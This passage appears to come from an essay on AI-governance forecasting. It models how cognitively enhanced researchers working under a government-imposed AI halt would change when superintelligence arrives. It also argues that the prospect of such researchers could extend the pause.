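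If governments followed this plan, enhancement would largely determine when AI arrived. Superintelligence would arrive in year *T* + *D*, where *T* is the year enhanced researchers start and *D* is how many years they need to learn to build it safely. If they started in 2055 and needed 20 years, it would arrive in 2075, and if they started in 2045, it would arrive in 2065. So if the halt were certain to last until someone solved the safety problem, better enhancement would bring AI sooner, even though the plan's proponents want AI delayed.

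Governments might not keep a halt on AI going long enough for enhanced researchers to finish their work. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen calls a pause the top priority but writes that "in the long run, you still need an out". Enhancement might provide one, and governments might be more willing to continue a halt if they expected it to end well. Suppose a halt would otherwise collapse in 2040, with AI arriving in 2044, but the promise of enhanced researchers keeps it in place until they finish in 2075. Enhancement would then have helped delay AI by 31 years. A forecaster should represent this as a longer or more likely pause, not as a lower speed-up factor *m*, because the delay would come from governments' decisions and could begin before any enhanced researcher existed.
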